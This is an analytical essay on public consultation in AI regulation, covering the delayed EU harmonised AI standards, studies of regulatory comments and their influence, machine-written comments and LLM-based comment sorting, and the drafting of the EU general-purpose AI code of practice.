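The standards were due in August 2025, but in April CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. According to a presentation in a 2025 document from the Council of the EU, the causes were the technical difficulty, the time needed for consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. The committee's meeting in May 2025 brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, and over 1,000 more specialists sat on national committees that follow its work, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI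 standards*. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

At meetings from 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the ordinary working groups "for information and final comments". They also allowed the committee to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive, but kept the 12-week enquiry. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

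The most important change for the public was in how comments are handled. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if the committee skips the Formal Vote, it will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The published text could therefore contain a serious mistake that someone had already proved during the enquiry.

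Leaders of several of the AI standards projects objected in a letter that the small drafting groups violated the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that drafters also thought the change would probably cause serious harm to standardisation. CEN and CENELEC answered that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that the drafting group was made up of experts already active in the work, and that every member and stakeholder could still comment at the enquiry.

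The objectors have a reasonable case on the rules. The ordinary regulations let a committee skip the Formal Vote only when it has accepted no technical changes, and a committee that postpones all the comments has literally accepted none. But the same regulations require it to analyse the comments and decide how to handle each one, which it can hardly do if it resolved to postpone them all before the enquiry opened. In English law, a public body that did this would very probably fail the fourth requirement, because the replies could not affect the decision it was consulting on. A national body could still force changes by voting against the whole draft, but that would be a drastic way to correct one clause.

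The boards allowed direct publication but did not require it, so JTC 21 may still accept changes and hold a Formal Vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in November that the committee's chair had prepared an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns. The case for urgency has also weakened since October 2025, because the AI Omnibus has postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

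The drafts were at different stages when the boards acted. The working group on quality management had unanimously agreed its text, which was open to public enquiry until 22 January 2026. The cybersecurity draft was with the Commission for a preview before its enquiry. The group on risk management was still working through requests to reconsider parts of its text, and the groups on datasets and bias expected only working drafts by December. In February 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had not yet published a reference to any harmonised standard for the AI Act. iTeh Standards' catalogue *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* listed 24 published standards from the committee in May 2026, but that figure is a poor measure of progress on the Act because JTC 21 also adopts international standards and works on subjects outside the Commission's request.

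### Standards for evaluating frontier models

None of these projects is a standard for evaluating frontier models. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the general-purpose models that developers may build them on. Providers of those models rely mainly on the code of practice.

In November 2025 ETUC listed two ISO and IEC documents on testing AI systems as close to publication, one an overview and the other on verification and validation. Two more were in development, one on assessing the quality of systems that answer text prompts and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. These documents could give evaluators a common vocabulary and method. But even with a general method for red teaming, a regulator would still have to decide which dangerous capabilities to test, how many attempts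 to allow and what score should stop a release.

All four are technical specifications, a type of document that ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing. Under the 2026 rules, a technical specification needs only a working draft and an eight-week vote of national bodies, with no enquiry stage. This suits a fast-moving field, but technical specifications get less outside scrutiny than full standards. A regulator that writes one into a binding rule cannot assume that the public has had a chance to comment on it.

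### Whether consensus can replace public consultation

Defenders of the committee system can argue that it gives objectors more influence than public consultation does. A committee member can argue over the wording for months, and the chair must try in good faith to resolve any sustained opposition, whereas a consultee sends in a comment and hopes that an official reads it. Committees are probably also better at finding technical mistakes, because a security engineer who thinks one attempt per exercise is too few can question the person who proposed that number.

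The argument depends on who the members of JTC 21 are, which is surprisingly hard to find out. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55 per cent in all. The Commission pointed instead to a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

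Both counts could be accurate, since they may cover different sets of people, and an independent expert in one could be a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot check the counts because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission has no official figures either. It considers a large role for industry reasonable because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

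Taking part requires money and, above all, time, because projects last for years and one expert can attend only a limited number of working groups. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover every subject, from toys to machinery. The funding has had some effect on AI standards work. The small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer group has experts in every working group. But the environmental group seems mainly to monitor the work, and the Commission acknowledges that all four still struggle with long projects and the cost of attending. They also cannot vote on the final text, because only the national bodies can.

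A committee can also follow its procedures and still be captured. In *Allied Tube v Indian Head* (1988), American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely adopted safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where a proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's rules did not forbid this. The US Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable under competition law, which gave the plastic manufacturer a remedy. Someone worried about fire safety would have found it much harder to bring such a case.

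Some choices in a standard are not technical. In the letter that opened her inquiry into the AI standards, the European Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. Expertise alone can't settle those choices, so consensus among experts does much more for better decisions, the first purpose of consultation in *Moseley*, than for fairness or democratic participation. The Ombudsman wrote to the Commission again in May 2026, and the inquiry was still open in June.

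University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw to take the most contested digital standards away from private committees. The Commission would instead preside over these standards and issue them as common specifications. This would improve accountability because governments would vote on the text and courts could review it. But the public's usual comment period would fall from 12 weeks to four, the period the Commission normally allows on its own draft rules, unless the Commission chose to offer more.

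## What studies find about who comments and whether comments change rules

By one count, companies and consultancies hold more than half the seats on the European AI standards committee. Companies also send most of the comments on some American regulations. Much of the research on comments is American, partly because federal agencies publish drafts, comments and final rules online, where researchers can compare them.

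### Who comments

Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA rules that limited toxic air pollution from particular industries in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Industry sent about 81 per cent of the comments during the comment period, and public interest groups sent 4 per cent. The gap was wider before the EPA published a proposal, when industry averaged 84 informal communications with the agency per rule and public interest groups averaged 0.7.

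These figures measure how active each side was, not whether it persuaded anyone, and the imbalance was probably larger than usual because of the subject. A limit on emissions costs a few plants a great deal, while each person who breathes cleaner air gains only a little. A rule on testing frontier models would create similar incentives, since a handful of developers would pay for the tests and the benefit would be spread across everyone a dangerous model might harm.

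More individuals comment on rules with a higher public profile, but their comments differ from those of organisations. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American group that favours stronger regulation, reports an analysis of more than 52,000 comments on five climate and energy rules. Its researchers found a large gap between experienced organisations, which submit a great deal of information, and individuals or smaller groups.

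Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of comments on AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information, then removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages. Companies wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664, more than any other type of commenter. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the short comments that were removed, so the study describes organised commenters much better than the public.

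Earlier researchers had warned of information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in public comments alone. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as companies, including far more legal material. Thirty-eight commenters from companies, universities, trade associations and civil society made 55 per cent of the self-citations.

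However, citations are a limited measure of the information in a comment. A developer that describes how its own model behaves in tests may cite nothing and still tell the regulator something nobody else knows. The study also covers only written comments, and companies can reach officials in other ways.

Governments do little to correct the imbalance. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of three governments' consultations on AI risks, found that all three relied heavily on official websites to collect comments, and that the US government made few attempts to reach particular groups. People who don't already follow AI policy are unlikely to find a consultation posted on such a site.

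*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) compares the positions that companies and other groups took in public consultations on EU rules for AI. All types of commenter supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about the technology than other commenters did and wanted looser rules. The study doesn't show whose requests the EU accepted.

### How agencies respond

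Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from between 1994 and 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with the content of the final rules, and found that business commenters influenced that content but others did not. Business influence grew as the business share of the comments rose. Earlier US studies had found little sign that companies had special influence over final rules.

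Agencies seem more willing to change a rule's wording than its substance. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the text succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often.

An agency's discussion of a comment in a final rule is poor evidence that the comment changed the rule. According to Tran and colleagues, Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit, which is plausible because American courts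 require agencies to answer significant comments.

*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026), a working paper, examines comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, between 2010 and 2022. The regulator cited high-quality comments more often, but gave no extra attention to committee chairs or members of the majority party. This paper also measures responsiveness by citation, so it does not show whether the comments changed the rules.

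Mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation's supporters send identical or nearly identical comments, seem to achieve little. *Lost in the Flood* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,049 such campaigns on 22 EPA rule-makings between 2012 and 2017. The agency responded to the great majority of them but cited them at lower rates than other comments, and the study found little consistency between what campaigners wanted and what the rules contained.

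An agency can defend discounting duplicate comments on technical questions, because repeating an argument doesn't make it more correct. Discounting them is harder to defend when the question is how much risk the public should accept, because the number of people who object is then relevant, even if they all use the same words.

### Why a match between a comment and a change does not prove influence

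Suppose a regulator proposes that testers make one attempt at each hacking exercise, a security firm asks for fifty in a comment, and the final rule requires fifty. The firm may have persuaded the regulator, or the regulator's own staff may have run more trials and reached the same conclusion without reading the comment.

Shapiro raises the possibility that agencies "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can make planned concessions and look responsive. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord found little evidence that public pressure campaigns helped the groups that ran them, and suggested that groups may decide whether to campaign partly on how likely they are to win. If so, researchers who simply compare outcomes with and without campaigns could credit a campaign with a success the group already expected, or miss the effect of a campaign the group started when it was losing.

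Influence can also occur without producing a match. If a company persuades officials during one of those 84 early communications, the proposal already contains what it wanted, so officials have no reason to change the text later. A company that talks an agency out of making a proposal leaves even less evidence of its influence.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, show how much the result can depend on what is compared. They used language models to divide EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions, and to match 70,075 comments to them. They compared each obligation in the draft with its final version. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the rest.

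Those figures pool 12,243 obligations from 29 rule-makings, so they may partly reflect controversial rules attracting both more comments and more revisions. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule-making, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the much-discussed ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes 1 and is therefore consistent with no association. Obligations with at least one opponent and those with at least one supporter had similar revision rates. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter in the sample had addressed.

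The sample may explain part of the last result. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, the format many organisations use for their detailed submissions. Only 1,634 of the 70,075 comments that Fan and Yao analysed came from attachments, so they could have missed many of the comments most likely to discuss a particular clause.

Comments on general AI policy are even harder to trace. The US government's 2025 request for input on the AI Action Plan asked for ideas without publishing a draft. Researchers can show that the finished plan agrees with a company's submission, but they have no earlier version to compare it with. Tran and colleagues had the same difficulty because many of the proposals and requests in their collection had not yet led to a regulation.

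### Whether procedure slows rules seriously

American lawyers have argued for decades that procedure has "ossified" rule-making, because agencies must do so much analysis, consultation and legal preparation that they make rules too slowly or give up. If this were true of notice and comment in general, it would be a strong argument against using the procedure to make rules for models that change within months.

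Yackee and Yackee tested the claim in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. Their results "largely disconfirm" it. Agencies issued many rules and did so relatively quickly. Procedural constraints seemed to speed rules up, though this effect might fade or reverse as a proposal grew older. Yackee and Yackee extended the work back to 1950 in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), they used a survey of 1,460 state agency leaders, which also suggested that agencies issue many rules.

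Pierce, a law professor, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that "quickly" needs a standard of comparison. He proposed two standards, the deadlines that Congress sets, which agencies rarely meet, and the judgement of people who know the agencies well, many of whom consider the problem serious. The deadlines are independent of the agencies. But a missed deadline doesn't show why the agency was late, and the cause may be a staff shortage, a political dispute or an unrealistic deadline.

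Averages across all agencies can also obscure how slow some of them are. Henson reports that between 1981 and 2010 the federal workplace safety agency took an average of 93 months to produce a standard after beginning formal consideration. A 60-day comment period would be about 2 per cent of that time. If the agency's comment periods were of ordinary length, most of the delay must have come from elsewhere, even though answering the comments takes longer.

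The evidence is against a general claim that procedure paralyses agencies. It is much weaker on whether an agency can make a contested, highly technical rule within a year, because a count of all federal rules includes many routine ones and leaves out any that an agency never began because the work looked too daunting.

### Fake and machine-written comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received about 22 million comments. According to *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019), more than 21 million showed signs of search-and-replace, in which a program varies the words of a template. Real people also use templates, so this does not prove fraud. In 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were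 fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, mostly in the names of real people who had not agreed. A single college student had submitted more than 7 million opposing it, under invented names.

Weiss tested whether officials would notice machine-written comments that did not share a template. He used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to the federal comment website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. He later withdrew them. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reports that the site blocked one of the internet addresses he used but accepted submissions from the others. In a related survey, 108 people tried to sort 26 comments into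 human-written and machine-written ones. They were right 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

Language models have improved greatly since then, but researchers who study comments still rely on finding repeated text. Balla and colleagues identified campaigns by their identical or nearly identical wording, and Tran and colleagues removed comments that were more than 90 per cent similar. Neither method would detect a campaign whose organiser had a model rewrite every comment from scratch. The comments Fan and Yao studied date from 2010 to 2022, mostly before such models were widely used. None of these studies estimates how many recent comments language models wrote.

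The harm to a regulator depends on how it uses the comments. If a machine-written comment correctly points out that a test measures the wrong thing, the regulator needs to fix the test regardless of who wrote the comment. False names do much more damage when officials treat comments as a sign of public opinion. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies count form letters as evidence of how widely people hold a view, but not as independent technical evidence, and that they flag near-duplicates generated by a single organisation. This is sensible for form letters, but comments generated by one organisation may no longer resemble each other, which would make them hard to flag.

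### Software that sorts the replies

Governments now use language models to read comments as well. The British government's tool, Consult, proposes themes for each consultation question and assigns every reply to one or more of them. An archived government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, puts the cost of analysing about 500 consultations a year at £20 million and says early tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods.

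Evaluators usually report an F1 score, which measures how far the tool's labels agree with a human reviewer's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is twice the number of matching labels, divided by the number the tool assigned plus the number the reviewer assigned. If Consult assigns ten labels to a batch of replies, a reviewer assigns eleven, and eight match, the score is 16/21, or 0.76.

| Consultation | Tool against reviewers (F1) | Other results |
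|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Reviewers left 60% of replies unchanged |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | Human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other |
| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits | 0.816 | Reviewers left 73% unchanged; two reviewers gave identical labels for 65% |

*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, by French, Ryall and colleagues, found that the themes in the Scottish results were in almost the same order as in expert reviewers' rankings. The figures for the water consultation come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In the benefits evaluation, by far the largest, 125 people checked 87,738 responses to questions. The UK government concluded that Consult's results matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' results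 matched one another.

By this measure, Consult performs about as well as an official. The measure may slightly overstate its performance, because reviewers who start from Consult's label can accept one they would not have chosen alone. The median review in the Scottish trial took 23 seconds, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*.

A more basic difficulty is that language models can organise the arguments in the same comments quite differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on an American rule about the food that shops must stock to take part in a benefits programme. The models identified support or opposition correctly for about 93 to 96 per cent of a checked sample. But two models produced about 235 themes on average and the other two about 150, and their labels hardly overlapped, though some of the difference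 was only in vocabulary. When the researchers supplied a fixed list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared, which they attributed to the list hiding them. A person who reviewed 40 of the comments after seeing the models' labels often added an interpretation that none of the models had offered.

Sorting errors may also affect some groups more than others. The British Department for Transport has developed its own sorting tool with the Alan Turing Institute, and Computer Weekly quotes the developers' warning that a model may do worse on replies in poor English or slang. If so, the tool would sort replies from a company's lawyers more accurately than replies from the people officials already find hardest to reach.

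None of these scores directly measures conscientious consideration, which in England requires officials to weigh the substance of the replies. A decisive objection may appear only once. If one security firm explains why fifty attempts would turn a 5 per cent score into 92 per cent, a tool could correctly file its reply under "concerns about test design" with 300 vaguer ones. The F1 score would be perfect, but officials might never see the calculation. The British technology department (DSIT) said in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation* that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reviewing every response, although officials would always check the themes and how the tool had sorted the replies. For a technical rule that receives a few hundred substantial comments, it would be safer for somebody to read them all.

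### What the evidence supports for each requirement

The air-pollution study gives regulators a reason to worry about who speaks to them at the formative stage, before they publish anything. English law lets a body form a preference before it consults. If it has heard only from developers by then, a fair consultation may come too late to balance their influence. A public log of early meetings would let researchers study this early influence properly. They still could not observe whether officials were willing to change their minds, and given Shapiro's point about over-proposing, even a large concession would not prove that they were.

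None of these studies tests whether people send better replies when a regulator gives better reasons. According to Tran and colleagues, a survey of 115 former EPA regulators found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. One can infer that people would struggle to provide these about a test they know little about. A regulator could check this cheaply by giving randomly chosen groups of consultees shorter and fuller versions of the same document and comparing their replies.

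The research on ossification concerns procedure as a whole, so it can't show whether 30 days is enough for a proposal on model testing or whether 60 would lead more hospitals and charities to comment. But the findings do make it harder for an agency to claim it has no time for comments at all.

On conscientious consideration, Love's results suggest that an agency can write a long response to comments without changing the rule. That is lawful if the agency had good reasons, but counting changes cannot show whether it did. The evaluations of sorting tools do not show whether serious objections reach the officials who make the decision, though this would be easier to test. Before a consultation opens, someone outside the team could write a few replies that each contain one serious and correct technical objection, and later check whether those officials heard about the objections.

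## The record of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Outsiders seldom learn why a consultation changed a text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial exception, because its drafters explained many of their changes in the drafts. One example is the duty to have outside experts assess a model before its release. Readers can follow this duty from draft to draft and see which objections the drafters say they acted on.

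### Three drafts and a late final text

The AI Office sought views before anyone had drafted the code. The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 30 July, invited model providers, other businesses, civil society groups, rights holders and academics to respond. Akin's *EU Extends Deadline to Participate in Development of General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reported that the AI Office had extended the deadline to 18 September, which gave people seven weeks in all. The office received 427 submissions.

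The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024) set a deadline of 25 August for applications to join the drafting. The Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives nearly 1,400 participants in the first round. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, counts nearly 400 approved organisations. These figures probably measure different things, since one organisation could send several people.

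Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office appointed them to chair four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Unlike the members of a standards committee, the groups' other participants could only comment, and the chairs decided what to do with the comments.

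| Subject of consultation | Opened | Closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening questions | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |
| Commission guidelines | 22 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 30 |

The Commission published every draft, but the chairs invited written comments only from participants and observers, through a dedicated form or survey. A hospital that first heard of the code when the third draft appeared could read it but had no obvious way to comment. The first draft drew 354 submissions and the second drew 336.

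The third draft came out about three weeks later than planned, and the chairs missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 for the finished code. The Commission published the final version on 10 July. The AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board published their assessment of it on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties on model providers began to apply.

The guidelines in the last row of the table concerned which models and companies those duties cover. One open question was when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. The AI Office had planned to publish its answer around the same time as the final code. Small companies that adapt existing models therefore had to comment on the third draft before they knew how far the code would apply to them.

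### How the duty to use outside assessors changed

The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) commits signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before they deploy a model with such a risk. The chairs suggested the AI Office and other third parties as testers but did not say how much testing was sufficient. They asked participants when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, who should count as a suitable evaluator, and how to allow for the industry's immaturity.

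Participants disagreed sharply about outside assessment. The chairs explained in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that some wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. The chairs narrowed the duty so that a provider would need outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

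The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped the condition about expertise but defined the exemption for similar models much more tightly. Providers had to obtain outside assessments for every systemic risk identified, unless they had safely derived the model from an earlier one or it was at least as safe as a suitable model already on the market. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model had to score no higher than the older one on any relevant benchmark, among other conditions. If the older model completed 55 per cent of a set of hacking exercises and the new one completed 60 per cent, the new model would not qualify, even if its developer believed that better safeguards made up for the difference.

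The chairs linked most of their changes to particular objections:

| Objection | Change |
|---|---|
| There are too few qualified assessors. | The third draft delayed the duty to 2 November 2025. |
| The duty could become official approval before release. | Under the second draft, results were due only when the model went on the market, and providers could disagree with them. |
| Assessors might not protect trade secrets. | The third draft let providers refuse to work with them. |
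| It is unclear when two models are similar. | The third draft listed criteria. |
| The AI Office should not be the assessor. | The third draft let providers choose any qualified assessor. |
| Outside researchers should not have unrestricted access to released models. | The third draft let providers offer access through an ordinary programming interface and set stricter criteria for sensitive versions. |

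Shapiro's distinction between requests for clearer wording and requests for substantive changes is hard to apply here. Participants asked the chairs to clarify what "similarity" meant, and the chairs' answer made the duty stricter for any developer whose new model outperformed those already on the market.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, thought the third draft much weaker overall than the first. But it welcomed the change to outside assessment, saying it made it harder for providers to exclude themselves. Industry groups called the requirement burdensome, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

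*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional. It proposed that the code encourage such an assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them and qualified assessors were available. The second draft had treated the first two conditions as alternatives rather than requiring both. Under the proposal, the code would not have encouraged a large developer with a strong testing team to seek outside assessment, because the developer would already have had the expertise.

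The chairs did not accept this. The final code requires independent external evaluations unless the model is similarly safe or safer, or the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

These explanations are better evidence of influence than a match between a comment and a change, because the drafters identified the connection. But they are still the drafters' account, and they usually attribute an objection to "stakeholders" or "providers" without naming anybody. In the second draft, the chairs described both sides' views on outside assessment. Their summary in the third draft dealt mostly with requests for clarity and providers' concerns, and did not mention the people who had wanted mandatory testing.

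### The dispute over discrimination

Large companies got more of what they wanted on the choice of risks. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers must assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in lobbying papers to argue that it should be optional, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for providers to consider.

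Members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, accusing the drafters of reinterpreting and narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The lobbying papers show what the companies asked for, but they do not establish that the chairs moved discrimination because of those requests. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Less capable models discriminate too, so the chairs could have concluded independently that discrimination often does not meet this definition.

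### Who could talk to the drafters

The largest dispute about the process concerned workshops that the chairs held for model providers. The Commission had announced the workshops at the start because the code was mainly addressed to providers, and its AI Office planned to publish records of them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited were American companies, fifteen in all, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that other participants never received the minutes.

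Those participants could attend working group meetings and plenaries but found it hard to speak there. They had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, where others voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or type comments, only send emojis. An official of the European Writers' Council, who had asked for a list of individual participants and not received one, wrote down the names on her screen to look for allies afterwards. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

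The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels" (quoted in Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is a fair description of the written surveys but not of the workshops, which the chairs listed as a separate part of the process in the second and third drafts.

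There was a reasonable case for meeting providers separately, because they know how their models behave in testing and a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. The workshops could still have gone ahead with published minutes, which would have let others respond to what providers said.

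Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* makes the more serious allegation that the leading American providers had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version as the work drew to a close. If this is correct, those companies could object to wording that nobody else had seen. Most other criticism of the process comes from campaigners and anonymous participants, but the workshops are documented, and several participants criticised other parts of the process under their own names.

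### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office hired three outside organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included the largest technology companies.

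These ties don't prove that anyone distorted the code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said the ties were not necessarily a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. How much they matter depends largely on what the consultants did. Sources said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises comments can weaken an objection without editing the code, and the consultants earned money from the companies' products or memberships. Wavestone refused to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy.

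In June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (also described in Kroet). The two groups argued that EU rules obliged the Commission to reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

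The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI that the Ombudsman described, none of which concerns the consultants. The Ombudsman may have closed the case or never opened an inquiry. Either way, the code went ahead without a known finding on whether the Commission had properly checked the consultants' interests.

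### Drafting without procedural rules

Law professor Martin Ebers criticised the whole drafting method in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). European standards bodies follow a detailed regulation, but the code's drafters had only Article 56 of the AI Act. In his view, a process with about 1,000 participants and a very short timetable therefore lacked structured rules, transparency and democratic safeguards. He also argued that the chairs had used this freedom to add duties that the Act does not contain. His first example was outside assessment before release.

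The chairs thought their approach was consistent with Recital 114, the passage on testing in the Act's preamble. Industry critics read the recital as letting providers choose between internal and external testing. Fuller consultation could not have settled this disagreement about what the Act means. Published rules that set comment periods and specified who would see meeting records and late drafts could still have prevented several of the other disputes.

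Ebers overstated the lack of political involvement, since the chairs met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. He also assumed that the Commission would formally approve the code, and the AI Omnibus has since removed its power to do so. But he was right that the code would influence enforcement.

### The code and the four requirements

The English requirements for a fair consultation did not bind the AI Office or the chairs, but they are useful for comparing the code's consultation with those that English courts have examined.

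Most of the drafting took place at a formative stage. The chairs published an incomplete text, asked open questions and twice made large changes. The summer 2024 consultation came too early to count, because there was no proposal to discuss until the first draft. The civil society workshop came too late if participants were told to expect only minor changes.

The chairs explained their decisions better than many of the bodies in the English cases did. Consultees who opposed outside assessment, or wanted more of it, could read why the chairs had taken a middle course. The chairs' evidence was less detailed than their reasons. They repeated the claim that qualified assessors were scarce and changed the duty because of it, but in the explanations beside the duty they did not say how many assessors there were or which risks they could assess. A participant who ran a testing company would have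 found it difficult to rebut such a general claim.

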